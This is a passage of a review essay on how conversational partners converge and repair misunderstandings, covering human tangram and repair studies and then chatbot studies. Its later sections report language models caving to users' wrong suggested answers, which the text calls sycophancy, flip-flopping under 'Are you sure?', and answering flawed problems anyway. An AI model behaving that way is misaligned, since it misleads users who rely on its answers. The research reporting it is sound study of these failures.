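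Descriptions could get shorter for simpler reasons. Within each trial, directors also used fewer words as they went on, because fewer figures remained that the matcher could confuse with the next one. Descriptions shortened by 4.6 words per position on the first trial, but by only 0.4 on the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that if directors had only been giving enough information to pick out one of the remaining figures, this decrease would have been the same on every trial. They conclude that directors came to rely on descriptions the matcher had already accepted. The comparison is a little unfair, because a director using only eight words can't drop 4.6 of them at every position.

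Krauss and Weinheimer's earlier finding is more persuasive. Their speakers also tended to shorten their descriptions with repetition, but only if their listeners could speak in return, so practice at describing the figures was not enough. Matchers did contribute a good deal in the Stanford experiment, where they asked for more detail on 36% of the figures in the first trial and on about 3% in the last. In another tangram experiment, *Conceptual (mis)match in dialogue*, pairs found it harder to settle on one expression for a picture if they had first seen it differently from each other.

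### Conceptual pacts and figures that nobody discussed

Brennan and Clark (1996), in *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation*, tested whether speakers' use of such names depends on their partner. Pairs of people matched cards showing everyday objects. When several cards showed shoes, speakers needed a specific name such as "loafer". Later the set contained only one shoe, so "shoe" would have been enough, but speakers often kept saying "loafer" to the same partner. With a new partner, they were more likely to go back to "shoe". Brennan and Clark call this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two speakers on how to describe a thing.

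A pact could be little more than a proper name for one object. It could also change how both partners see similar objects, and would then be a much better example of shared meaning. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, tested these possibilities with 151 pairs. Each participant first typed descriptions of 20 tangrams alone. The partners then played a describing game with 10 other tangrams, five of which were the target in every round and five only once. Finally, they described the original 20 again, this time for each other but without any feedback. Some of the original 20 looked like figures in the game, for instance because both resembled a person walking.

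Ji and colleagues used a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, or vector, and compared descriptions by the cosine similarity of their vectors. For vectors *u* and *v* this is *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The game worked as in the earlier experiments. Pairs became faster, more accurate and briefer, and they improved more on the repeated figures than on the others, so general practice can't fully explain the improvement. The cosine similarity between partners' descriptions of figures they had never discussed also rose, by an estimated 0.03.

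This change is small, and its cause is uncertain. If pacts spread to similar figures, the change should be larger for figures that resembled those discussed repeatedly than for figures that resembled those discussed once. It was slightly larger, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Ji and colleagues call the evidence strong because the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses fit the data, was 15.5 in favour of a difference. They also report a probability of 0.94, which is about the same odds. So pacts probably spread a little, but much of the increase doesn't seem to have depended on repeated discussion. Partners may have picked up each other's general style of description, or written differently because they now had a reader.

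### How much of this is automatic

Priming alone doesn't easily explain Brennan and Clark's result. If speakers said "loafer" merely because the word was still active in their minds, a new listener should have made no difference. People's beliefs about a partner affected their wording in other experiments too. *A model of rational interlocutors* describes one in which people reused a computer's words more when a start-up screen presented it as a basic system rather than an advanced one. In another, people describing postcards of New York used bare place names if they believed their listener was a New Yorker, and fuller descriptions if not.

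Other experiments favour Pickering and Garrod, who think that people work out what their partner knows mainly when something has gone wrong. Speakers under time pressure ignored what they knew about the listener's point of view when describing objects, but often took it into account when they had more time. People pronounce a word less clearly when they repeat it, and in one study they did so even after switching to a listener who hadn't heard it before. But Hanna and colleagues (2003) found that, from the earliest moments of comprehension, listeners looked less at an object if they knew the speaker was unaware of it. Pickering and Garrod reply that the task was repetitive, involved few objects, and gave listeners explicit information about what the speaker didn't know.

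These results conflict less than the theories do. People seem able to choose words with a particular listener in mind, especially if they have time, while their pronunciation depends more on what they have just said or heard. Even grammatical priming depends partly on who is talking to whom. When two speakers took turns describing cards to a third person, hearing but not addressing each other, they copied each other's grammar less than two people in direct conversation did.

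The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff, who had analysed recorded conversations for nearly 40 years, objected in *Putting the interaction back into dialogue* (2004) that Pickering and Garrod's 2004 paper had left "actual interaction" out of their conception of dialogue. Their 2021 book, *Understanding Dialogue*, revises the model to include more interaction. The central idea is now a shared workspace, which contains what the speakers have said and the gestures and objects that both are attending to. Speakers predict what will come next in the workspace, compare the prediction with what they hear, and change their plans if the two don't match.

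*Mechanisms of alignment* (Gandolfi, Pickering and Garrod, 2022) describes a conversation in which a woman mentions that she has one class in the evening. Her partner asks, "On Mondays?" This doesn't fit what she expected him to know, so she notices that they have different ideas of her week and corrects him, "Wednesdays." He repeats "Wednesday", which shows her that he has understood. In the revised model, speakers continually judge whether they understand each other, but they don't need an elaborate theory of each other's beliefs. This brings Pickering and Garrod closer to Clark, though they still disagree about how much people routinely keep track of.

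### What correlated brain activity shows

Two people who come to represent a situation in the same way might also have similar brain activity. In *Speaker–listener neural coupling underlies successful communication*, Stephens, Silbert and Hasson (2010) scanned a woman's brain while she told an unrehearsed story from her life, then scanned 11 people as they listened to the recording. In many regions, the listeners' activity rose and fell with hers, usually after a delay. In some regions the listeners' activity came first, as if they were anticipating the story, and people who showed more of this earlier activity understood the story better. When people listened to a story in Russian, a language they didn't know, their activity no longer matched the speaker's.

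The Russian recording is an important control because it shows that hearing the same sounds as the speaker isn't enough to produce the coupling. The listeners apparently had to understand them. But a correlation shows only that activity in two brains rose and fell together, not what either person was representing. Two listeners could follow the same story closely and come away with opposite opinions of the woman who told it. No one disrupted the coupling to see whether understanding suffered.

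The listeners heard a recording, so they couldn't ask the speaker anything and she couldn't adjust the story to them. This is the most telling detail for the question of joint achievement. The listeners' activity also resembled one another's, although they never met. If the coupling reflects shared representations, these can arise without any interaction, as they presumably do among readers of the same novel.

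### Copying in ordinary conversation

Most of the evidence for priming comes from people solving a puzzle. In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) looked instead at everyday British conversations in two collections, one with 6,616 turns by 92 people and the other with 95,169 turns by 2,020 people. They compared the grammar of each turn with that of the other speaker's previous five turns, scoring each pair of turns from 0 (no grammatical structure in common) to 1 (word-for-word repetition).

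Any two English sentences are likely to share some grammar, so Healey and colleagues needed to know how much to expect by chance. They made artificial conversations by keeping one person's turns in order and inserting turns by other people, picked at random from the same collection. They also adjusted for shared words, since repeating a verb often means repeating the grammar that goes with it.

After that adjustment, people copied the grammar of the turn just before theirs less than expected by chance. The shortfall was 0.024 in the smaller collection and 0.011 in the larger one, and it mostly faded over the next few turns. These differences are small, but priming should have made people copy grammar more than chance, especially in the very next turn. People didn't repeat their own grammar more than chance either. They also repeated few words. In the larger collection the rate was about 9%,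 only three percentage points above chance.

Healey and colleagues think that people have to do something new with what the other person said if they want to move a conversation forward. In one of their examples, one speaker mentions that it is Eileen's anniversary and the other replies, "Oh bugger Eileen!" The second speaker repeats the name, but in a sentence with a very different purpose.

Some adjustment for shared words was necessary, because even in randomly paired turns, where the speakers could not have primed each other, turns that shared words tended to share grammar. But the adjustment could remove some real priming, because the interactive alignment model predicts that shared words bring shared grammar with them. The study also combined all kinds of grammatical structure, so it could have missed priming in the constructions that laboratories usually test, such as "offering the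 robber the banana", which are rare in ordinary talk. An earlier analysis by Reitter and colleagues found that people copied grammar more often than chance when describing a route face to face, but less often than chance in telephone conversations. Tasks that keep two people describing the same sort of thing may encourage them to copy.

### Convergence and the quality of joint decisions

Fusaroli and colleagues (2012), in *Coming to Terms*, asked whether convergence helps people do a task well. They had 16 pairs of Danish speakers look at two very brief displays of striped patches, one of which contained a patch with slightly stronger contrast than the rest. Each partner privately chose a display, and if they disagreed, they discussed it until they had a joint answer. Both had seen the same thing for a fraction of a second, so they mainly needed to work out which of them had seen it better.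 This is hard when they express their confidence in different terms, such as "I am almost sure" and "I think".

Fusaroli and colleagues found that partners generally adapted to each other's way of speaking, but pairs that adapted more overall didn't make better decisions. Pairs performed better the more they converged on the vocabulary that the task required. The lack of benefit from general convergence doesn't show that it did harm. The result for task vocabulary is a correlation, and pairs who were good at the task may have found it easier to settle on useful words.

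Fusaroli and Tylén (2015), in *Investigating Conversational Dynamics*, went back to the same recordings with different measures. They plotted how often people chose the second display against the difference in contrast. The more sensitive a person is to contrast, the steeper the slope *s* of this curve. The benefit of cooperating is then a ratio:

collective benefit = *s* of the pair's joint choices / *s* of the better partner

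A value above 1 means the pair did better together than its better member did alone, and a value below 1 means it did worse.

Fusaroli and Tylén then tried to predict this benefit from repeated patterns in the talk. One set of measures counted stretches in which a speaker reused the partner's words. Another counted patterns that recurred anywhere in the conversation, regardless of who was speaking, which would include a routine where one partner reports what they saw and the other decides. For word choice, after correcting for the number of predictors, reuse of the partner's words explained about 25% of the variation in benefit between pairs, while patterns in the whole conversation explained about 45%. Adding reuse of the partner's words to the whole-conversation patterns didn't improve the prediction. How consistently each person used their own words explained almost none of the variation.

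The study suggests that a good division of labour matters more than imitation, but it can't separate the two cleanly, because speakers who copy each other also create recurring patterns in the conversation as a whole. Reuse of the partner's words did predict better decisions when Fusaroli and Tylén considered it by itself, whereas the 2012 analysis of the same 16 pairs had found no benefit from general convergence. Whether convergence looks helpful evidently depends on how it is measured.

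### What partners achieve together

Evidence from human conversation strongly supports the causal claim. In Krauss and Weinheimer's work, speakers shortened their descriptions only when the listener could answer. Gandolfi and colleagues describe research showing that people even tell stories less well when the listener is distracted and gives poor feedback. Two people produce a brief, well-understood name for a tangram together, and a speaker who repeatedly describes the same figure to a silent listener is unlikely to arrive at one.

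The constitutive claim is harder to support with these experiments. Neither partner could make a conceptual pact alone, which is a reason to say that it belongs to the pair. But each leaves with a memory of the name and of the person they used it with. If we knew both memories, we could probably predict what the two would call the figure next time, which is all Schönherr would ask for. Participants in Ji and colleagues' experiment also described new figures more similarly when they got no feedback. The conversation may be joint while its results are two sets of matching changes, one in each person.

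How closely people copy each other is also a poor guide to how well they understand each other. Two people may talk about John without realising they are thinking of different Johns. In a version of the maze game with children, seven-year-olds stuck to their partner's way of describing the maze even when they should have tried another. Older children and adults were twice as likely to bring in a new scheme after failing to understand their partner's last description. People borrowed most from the computer when they had been led to think it was basic, so heavy copying can be a sign that a speaker doubts the partner's ability.

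Changing words can itself be useful. The maze players who already used "row" for numbered levels said "the bottom line" to show their partner that they meant something new. Someone who always copied their partner's words couldn't signal a difference this way.

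## Repair of misunderstanding, between people and with chatbots

When people misunderstand each other, they usually notice within a turn or two and repair the misunderstanding. The standard account of how they do this is Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks's *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977). The paper uses the word "repair" rather than "correction" because speakers often fix talk that contains no mistake, as when they search for a name, and let many real mistakes pass.

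The thing that needs fixing is the trouble source. Someone initiates repair by signalling that there is trouble, and someone completes it by supplying the fix, unless the attempt fails. "Self" means the person who produced the trouble source, and "other" means anyone else. The person who initiates a repair needn't be the one who completes it, so a repair can succeed in four ways. Suppose Ben had taken his sore knee to a pharmacist instead of a chatbot, and wanted to tell her that he was on blood thinners:

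- Self-initiated self-repair: Ben says, "I take blood pressure tablets, I mean blood thinners."
- Other-initiated self-repair: Ben says "blood pressure tablets", the pharmacist looks up from his record and asks, "Blood pressure?", and he says, "Sorry, blood thinners."
- Self-initiated other-repair: Ben can't find the word and says, "I take, what do you call them," and the pharmacist says, "Blood thinners?"
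- Other-initiated other-repair: Ben says "blood pressure tablets" and the pharmacist tells him, "You mean blood thinners."

Sometimes a speaker learns only from the reply that he was misunderstood. The warfarin and the ibuprofen are both on the counter when Ben asks how long he can take "these". The pharmacist thinks he means the warfarin and says probably for life. Ben says no, he meant the ibuprofen. This is called third-position repair because the correction comes third, after the misunderstood question and the answer that exposed the misunderstanding.

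Schegloff and colleagues found that speakers mostly repair their own talk. Speakers get the first chance to correct themselves, and listeners often pause briefly, which gives them another. Even listeners who know the answer tend to point out the problem and let the speaker fix it. In one recording, a boy playing water tag counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Another child waits for him to finish, then repeats the numbers as a question. The boy says "eleven" again, and he changes it to "seven" only after a third child asks "Eleven?"

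### How often people repair and how they share the work

For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues recorded friends and families talking in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Siwu (a language of Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 cases of a listener initiating repair in 48.5 hours of conversation, about one every 1.4 minutes. They didn't count cases where speakers corrected themselves, so the overall rate of repair must be higher.

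Listeners in every language used the same three types of signal. An open request, such as "Huh?", doesn't indicate where the trouble is. A restricted request, such as "Who?", picks out one part of what the speaker said. A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", proposes an understanding for the speaker to confirm. Listeners generally chose the most specific signal they could, and were much more likely to use "Huh?" if there had been noise or they had been busy with something else. A specific signal takes the listener more effort but saves the speaker from repeating everything. On average, the signal and the fix together were about as long as the turn that caused the trouble.

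Nearly half of these signals repeated some or all of the speaker's words. If we simply counted shared words, we would mistake this repetition for the listener's language converging on the speaker's, when the listener is repeating the words to signal a problem with them.

People type to chatbots, so written conversation may be a better comparison than face-to-face talk. Written questions are easy to ignore, and *Conversational repairs on Reddit* finds that the site's users commonly initiate repair but often leave it uncompleted.

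### Why neither party can do it alone

Repair requires the partner to be there, whereas someone can remember a conceptual pact or copy a phrase after their partner has left. When Ben asked how long he could take "these", he couldn't tell that the pharmacist had misunderstood until she answered. She couldn't tell until he corrected her, because his question made perfect sense to her as a question about warfarin.

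Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, argues that speakers in conversation rely on each other's replies to check whether they were understood. A reply shows how its speaker took the previous turn, usually without the speaker trying to show it. In one of his recordings, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer starts pointing out shelters, and she tells him that she meant the roads. If he had only nodded, she might have gone away believing that he had understood.

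Repair is the strongest evidence for the relational view in research on human conversation. It clearly supports the causal claim, because the same question leads to understanding or confusion depending on what both people do next. Schegloff's account comes close to the constitutive claim as well. He rejects the idea that people understand each other by having the same contents in their separate minds, and draws on the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who thought of common understanding as "an operation rather than a common intersection of overlapping sets". If Garfinkel is right, shared understanding consists in what people do together to check and restore it.

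Schönherr's objection still applies. The pharmacist habitually answers in a way that shows what she took Ben to mean, and Ben habitually speaks up when an answer doesn't fit. Someone who knew both habits could predict the repair. Repair also doesn't help Fred and Barney with Napoleon, since neither notices anything wrong.

### What chat logs show

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked for the same kinds of behaviour in logs of people using chatbots. Two of the datasets, WildChat and Bing Chat, record conversations with OpenAI's models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person plays the assistant. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label each turn, after checking its labels against their own on 30 conversations. Among other things, it marked whether a speaker asked for clarification ("Do you want a story or a plan to write one?"), asked a follow-up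 building on earlier turns, repaired a misunderstanding, or reworded an earlier request.

Repairs and rewordings made up about 23% of users' turns with chatbots, against 7% with human assistants. Many users also gave up and started a new session. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began by repairing or rewording a request from the previous half hour. About 12% of opening messages in WildChat repaired or reworded an earlier request, but after such an opening, the chance that the next message did the same was 30%. That could mean that early failures cause later ones, or just that some requests are hard.

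The best-known result is that the models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification. The humans in this comparison were the chatbots' users, who asked in 6% of turns, while the chatbots asked in 2%. People playing assistants also asked in only 2% of turns, so on this measure the chatbots were no worse than humans doing the same job. Follow-up questions show a clearer difference between chatbots and human assistants. Users asked nearly 16 times as many as chatbots did, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants. The chatbots also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, against 5% for human assistants. Shaikh and colleagues caution that direct comparison is difficult because the tasks in the three collections differ. Their annotators also disagreed at first about which questions were clarifications and which were follow-ups.

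### The Rifts benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues then built Rifts, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat that tests whether a model asks a question when, and only when, it should. Vishwarupe and colleagues count it among the benchmarks that score clarification and repair. To choose the messages, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model to forecast, from the opening message alone, what the user would do after the chatbot replied. They kept messages for which the forecast was correct and confident.

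If the user went on to repair, reword or clarify something, as with the message "I need to remove a heart", the model should have asked for clarification. If the user went on to ask follow-up questions, the model should have asked a follow-up question first. If the user did none of these, as with a precise question about converting one data type to another in the programming language Rust, the model should have just answered.

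The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They averaged 23%, while choosing at random among the three kinds of reply would score 33%. They replied correctly to 96% of the messages that needed no question and about 2% of the rest. A model that never asked anything would score about 25% if the four categories of message were equally large, so the low average mostly reflects one habit, not asking questions.

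A question may also not always be the best reply. Rifts labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as a message that calls for clarification. A chatbot could instead list the common causes and explain which symptoms should send someone to a doctor, and many people would prefer that to being asked how long it had hurt. Rifts would mark that reply wrong, and it would also mark a standard warning about blood thinners wrong.

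No Rifts scores for newer models appear to have been published, so Rifts provides little evidence about current chatbots. Some evidence suggests that they ask more questions. In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask questions on complex tasks more often than users interrupted it.

### Who does the repairing

Before Rifts, Pütz and Esposito (2024) argued in *Performance without understanding* that chatbots leave it to users to repair misunderstandings. They told ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, that they had dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke. ChatGPT replied as if the violin had broken, where a person might have asked which one did. They then tried several corrections. When they wrote that they hadn't meant the violin and that the bottle broke, ChatGPT got the story right. When they wrote only that "the other thing" broke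 and left them with pieces of glass, it apologised and replied that it sounded as if a bottle had been dropped, with no mention of the violin.

The user had to notice the misunderstanding, work out its cause and spell out the correction. Pütz and Esposito conclude that the chatbot takes part in repair without understanding what is being repaired, and that it succeeds only by accident. A handful of exchanges with one old model can't establish that conclusion, but they do show that the model handled a correction less reliably when the user left some of it unsaid, which is when people rely most on their conversational partner.

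The division of labour seems similar in the logs, on a larger scale. A human listener who isn't sure what you mean will often take the trouble to ask a specific question. The chatbots in WildChat and Bing Chat more often guessed or wrote a long answer that covered several possibilities. Users then had to find the part that applied to them or say what was wrong, and long answers take effort to read even though a chatbot can produce them easily.

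### What happens when a user challenges an answer

Pütz and Esposito also asked ChatGPT whether 9791 is a prime number. It is, but the chatbot said no. When they asked if it was sure, it apologised and said yes. When they asked if it was sure now, it went back to no. "Are you sure?" is an open request, a little like "Huh?", and gives the model no new information about the number. A good partner would check again and keep the answer if the check confirmed it.

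Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models 2,511 mathematics problems that had an answer and 2,600 faulty ones that didn't. In one of the faulty problems, Faye arranges her crayons in 16 rows with −6 crayons in each. A person would probably ask about the minus sign, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 multiplied the numbers and answered −96. The models solved between 85% and 98% of the sound problems, but none declined to give a definite answer to more than 45% of the faulty ones. The instruction to put a final answer in a box may have made this worse. Models often mentioned the fault and then answered anyway. A rough automatic classifier found such a mention in about 70% of Claude's wrong answers to faulty problems and 42% of those from Microsoft's Phi-4.

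The researchers then challenged every answer in three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure that its particular answer was correct, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was never the right answer.

| Model | Right answers to sound problems kept after a challenge | Response to a suggested answer of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% or more | No shift towards 36 |
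| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 98% | Large shift on faulty problems |
| Phi-4 | 97% or more | Moderate shift on faulty problems |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 57–69% | Large shift on faulty problems |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | Large shift on both kinds |

GPT-4o rarely changed its answers, so it kept most of its correct ones but also more than 70% of its wrong ones, whatever the challenge. Claude is the "second-guesser" in the paper's title, but it fits that description only on the faulty problems. On those, it corrected between 34% and 46% of its wrong answers after "Are you sure?" or the more specific challenge. When the user suggested 36, it corrected only 13% and gave 36 as its answer 1,127 times, which is a form of sycophancy.

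So the flip-flopping that Pütz and Esposito saw is avoidable, since GPT-4o hardly did it at all on sound problems. But a user who asks "Are you sure?" can't learn much from the reply without knowing which kind of model is answering, and few users know that. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, was the newest of the five models in the study. Lachenmaier and colleagues note that some of the five already had successors, so their percentages shouldn't be taken to describe current models.

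The "user" in this experiment was a script that sent every model the same words, so the differences between models come from the models. The wording of the challenge also mattered. Mistral kept 92% of its right answers when the challenge named the answer, but only 64% when it was just "Are you sure?" Both the model and the user's wording affect the outcome, as the causal claim predicts.

### Do clarifying questions make people check less?

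Chatbots that ask too little could be made to ask more, but Zheng, Zheng and colleagues found in *Is That Clear?* (November 2026) that this has a drawback. Their 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the rest straight away.

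Each decision came with firm requirements, and two of the three answers each participant received broke one of them. In the smart lock task, for instance, the lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that fit that preference but would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
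| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers whose fault the participant named | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and reported less need to double-check. They spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them, including more of the faulty ones. The differences in how often they named the fault and how often they opened the sources were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not clearly show that they became worse at spotting faults.

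Part of the higher acceptance is sensible, because participants who got no questions received options picked at random and so had more reason to want something changed. Requests based on preference fell from 19% of answers to 11% when the assistant asked questions. But the questions also seem to have made people less watchful about the things they had discussed. Participants who got questions accepted 60% of answers unchanged when the fault lay in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it lay elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether this happened because the exchange made the matter feel settled or because the answer visibly followed what the person had just said.

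If these rates held in general, people would accept fewer faulty answers only if clarifying questions reduced the share of faulty answers by more than a quarter (0.39 ÷ 0.52 = 0.75). A question that reveals that Ben takes warfarin would easily be worth asking. Asking whether he prefers tablets or capsules might make him feel well looked after without making him any safer.

GPT-5 helped draft the questions, but the researchers prepared all the answers in advance, so the study tested people's reactions rather than a model's skill. With a newer model that made fewer mistakes, lighter checking would do less harm, but people wouldn't necessarily check more. The result is a problem for the view that alignment is a sense of mutual understanding, because that sense grew stronger while the faulty answers stayed just as faulty.

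### Asking as a trainable habit

People who hold the model-level view can reply that if chatbots give in too easily when challenged or seldom ask questions, those are habits of the model, and developers can train better ones.

There is good evidence for the first part. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour, to teach models both when to ask and what to ask. Their reward for a question is based on how much the user's reply helps:

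gain = log *P*(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log *P*(right answer | conversation without it)

A separate model with fixed weights supplies the two probabilities. A question like "Could you tell me more?" will usually earn little reward, because the reply may not contain the missing fact. A second reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which discourages the model being trained from asking about everything. Li and colleagues report that the resulting skill carried over to other datasets. Instructing a model to clarify didn't work well in their experiments, because models either asked every time or asked vague questions.

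Instructions worked better for Shaikh and colleagues, but only because their forecasting model decided when to give them. With this help, the small version of Llama 3.1 scored 54% on Rifts. The comparison somewhat favors this setup, because a forecaster of the same kind had selected the test messages. Together, the two studies suggest that much of the difficulty is knowing when to ask.

Training a model can't supply the user's part in repairing a misunderstanding. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains models with simulated users who answer only a limited number of questions, without telling the models the limit. It then tests the models with real people, who write their own requests and stop when they like, and measures the burden on these people as well as the result. A model trained this way has to work with whatever information users are willing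 to give. But this is consistent with the model-level view, in which developers fit the model's policy to its likely users.

Ben would never have initiated repair, so the model had to do it by asking him a question, and its developer could train it to ask. Only Ben could answer, which makes the repair a joint achievement, but he would probably have answered correctly if anyone had asked.

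## Experiments that pair people with language models

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of students play a tangram game. A language model can now play either role or both, so researchers can keep the model fixed and change its partner.

### GPT-5 plays the tangram game

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, play a 50-round game with a single partner. In each round, the director typed a description of a target figure, and the matcher tried to pick it from a grid of ten. Both players then saw the target and the matcher's choice, and they swapped roles. Each figure was the target once in every block of ten rounds. Of the 109 students in the first experiment, some played with each other and some with GPT-5, and the researchers didn't tell them which. GPT-5 also played with a copy of itself.

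To measure shared wording, the researchers compared each description with the pair's previous description of the same figure. They divided the number of distinct words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. "The ice skater" and "ice skater, arms out" share two of five distinct words, for a score of 0.4.

| Pair | Correct picks, first to last block | Words per description | Shared wording |
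|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout; about twice the human level by the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

Mixed pairs improved, but still got about three in ten figures wrong in the last block. Two copies of GPT-5 started almost as badly but made hardly any mistakes from the fourth block on. Their descriptions were more than 50 words long and barely got shorter.

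People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. An automatic tagger classed 68% of the descriptions in human pairs as analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% in pairs of GPT-5 copies. The copies mostly listed shapes or mixed shapes with analogies. In mixed pairs, people often offered a short name that GPT-5 then didn't use. Human directors stuck more closely to an earlier description if it had succeeded. GPT-5 did the same when its matcher was a copy of itself, but not when its matcher was a person.

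The second experiment tested whether style alone explained these results by adding a "humanlike" prompt, which told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. Mixed pairs now wrote messages about as short as those of human pairs, and 59% of GPT-5's partners took it for a person, compared with 12% under the ordinary prompt. Mixed pairs also became slightly more accurate, but they still made clearly more mistakes than human pairs and shared less of their wording. Two copies of GPT-5 given the same prompt were brief and highly accurate.

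### One model with two kinds of partner

The model's policy π was the same in every game of the first experiment, but *J* (here the share of correct picks) ended at 99% with one kind of partner and about 70% with another. The people probably weren't the cause of the lower score, since students from the same pool reached 93% with each other. Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to form conventions is "a property of a dyad", or pair.

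People behaved differently too, writing longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. In *Human Alignment*, Tanguy, Janssens and colleagues (2025) studied a game where two players try to arrive at the same word. People also changed their strategy in this game when their partner was a language model, whether or not they knew it was one.

These results directly support the causal claim. They support the constitutive claim less strongly, because GPT-5 did poorly with people in general. We could describe that as a fact about GPT-5, that it plays this game badly with humans, and a developer who wanted to fix it would retrain the model. The evidence for the relational view would be stronger if some students had done very well with GPT-5 while others had done badly, but we can't tell from averages whether that happened.

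In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) reverse this design by comparing different machines rather than different people. They analysed games of Hanabi that people played with one of three AI programs, none of them a language model. Hanabi players see their partner's cards but not their own, and rely on hints that name only a colour or a number. The researchers calculated each played card's chance of failing, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. By this measure, the cards people played were about equally risky with all three programs (38% to 41%), but the actual failure rate ranged from 14.4% to 34.4% depending on the program. People failed less often with the two programs that chose hints by predicting what the person would do next, and those who had played with more than one program showed the same difference.

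So a program's way of giving hints mattered a great deal to its human partners, and games between programs would not have revealed this. In the AI-only games that Fukushima and colleagues simulated, the programs mostly played cards that were certain to succeed. Those plays required no inference beyond what the hints stated.

### Do people and models see the figures differently?

Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need shared interpretative biases, meaning similar tendencies in how they see a figure and divide it into parts. Two copies of GPT-5 have the same training, while a student and GPT-5 have little in common. The second experiment fits this explanation, because much of the gap remained after the change to GPT-5's style.

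The first block of the first experiment fits less well with the idea that two copies of GPT-5 see the figures similarly. If they did, they should have understood each other's opening descriptions better than a person did. But they scored 56%, compared with 54% for mixed pairs, so whatever the copies shared helped them only after feedback.

Memory is a simpler explanation. After one block, GPT-5 had every earlier description and its matching figure in its context. If its copy then repeated nearly the same 56 words, GPT-5 could have looked up the answer without interpreting the figure. A student, by contrast, is unlikely to remember 56 words about triangles. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) reshuffled the images in a similar game so that their listener model couldn't exploit this. But memory explains less of the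 second experiment, where GPT-5's names were short enough for anyone to remember and mixed pairs still struggled. A better explanation for that result is that people and GPT-5 saw the figures differently, although GPT-5 may also just have been poor at seeing tangrams.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a slightly newer model, GPT-5.2, using photographs of baskets in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*. (LVLMs are large vision-language models, which take in images as well as text.) A director described 12 baskets in order while a matcher arranged them. Partners could exchange as many messages as they liked and kept the same roles for four rounds. The 89 pairs covered all four combinations of people and GPT-5.2 in the two roles.

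Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%, and one pair settled on the name "scary rodent" for a basket. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started low and didn't improve, and the pair used far more words and turns than any other kind of pair. One of these human directors picked up GPT-5.2's habit of mentioning a rabbit basket's feet and described the basket as "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 confirmed the choice but added the rabbit's red eyes back to the description.

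As a director, GPT-5.2 made some mistakes by losing its place in the list and describing the wrong basket. These errors would confuse any partner and had nothing to do with interpretation.

The accuracy of two copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77% over the four rounds, while Jones and colleagues' copies of GPT-5 improved. In a study by Zhao and Conwell, described in *TRACE* (2026), copies of five other models also failed to form conventions for tangrams the way people did. Different settings may explain part of the disagreement. Zeng and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning so that it would answer quickly, whereas Jones and colleagues left GPT-5's on at a low level. In follow-up games with reasoning on, copies of GPT-5.2 scored between 83% and 100% in every round. Zeng and colleagues see no evidence of common ground in these games because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but a pair that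 starts at 92% or 100% can't improve much.

The follow-up games also paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. These pairs ended with 8% to 63% right, below the 77% for two copies of GPT-5.2, as the theory of shared biases predicts. But Zeng and colleagues ran each follow-up at most twice. Pairs that included Claude got only 25% to 33% right in the first round, which suggests a more basic problem than seeing the baskets differently.

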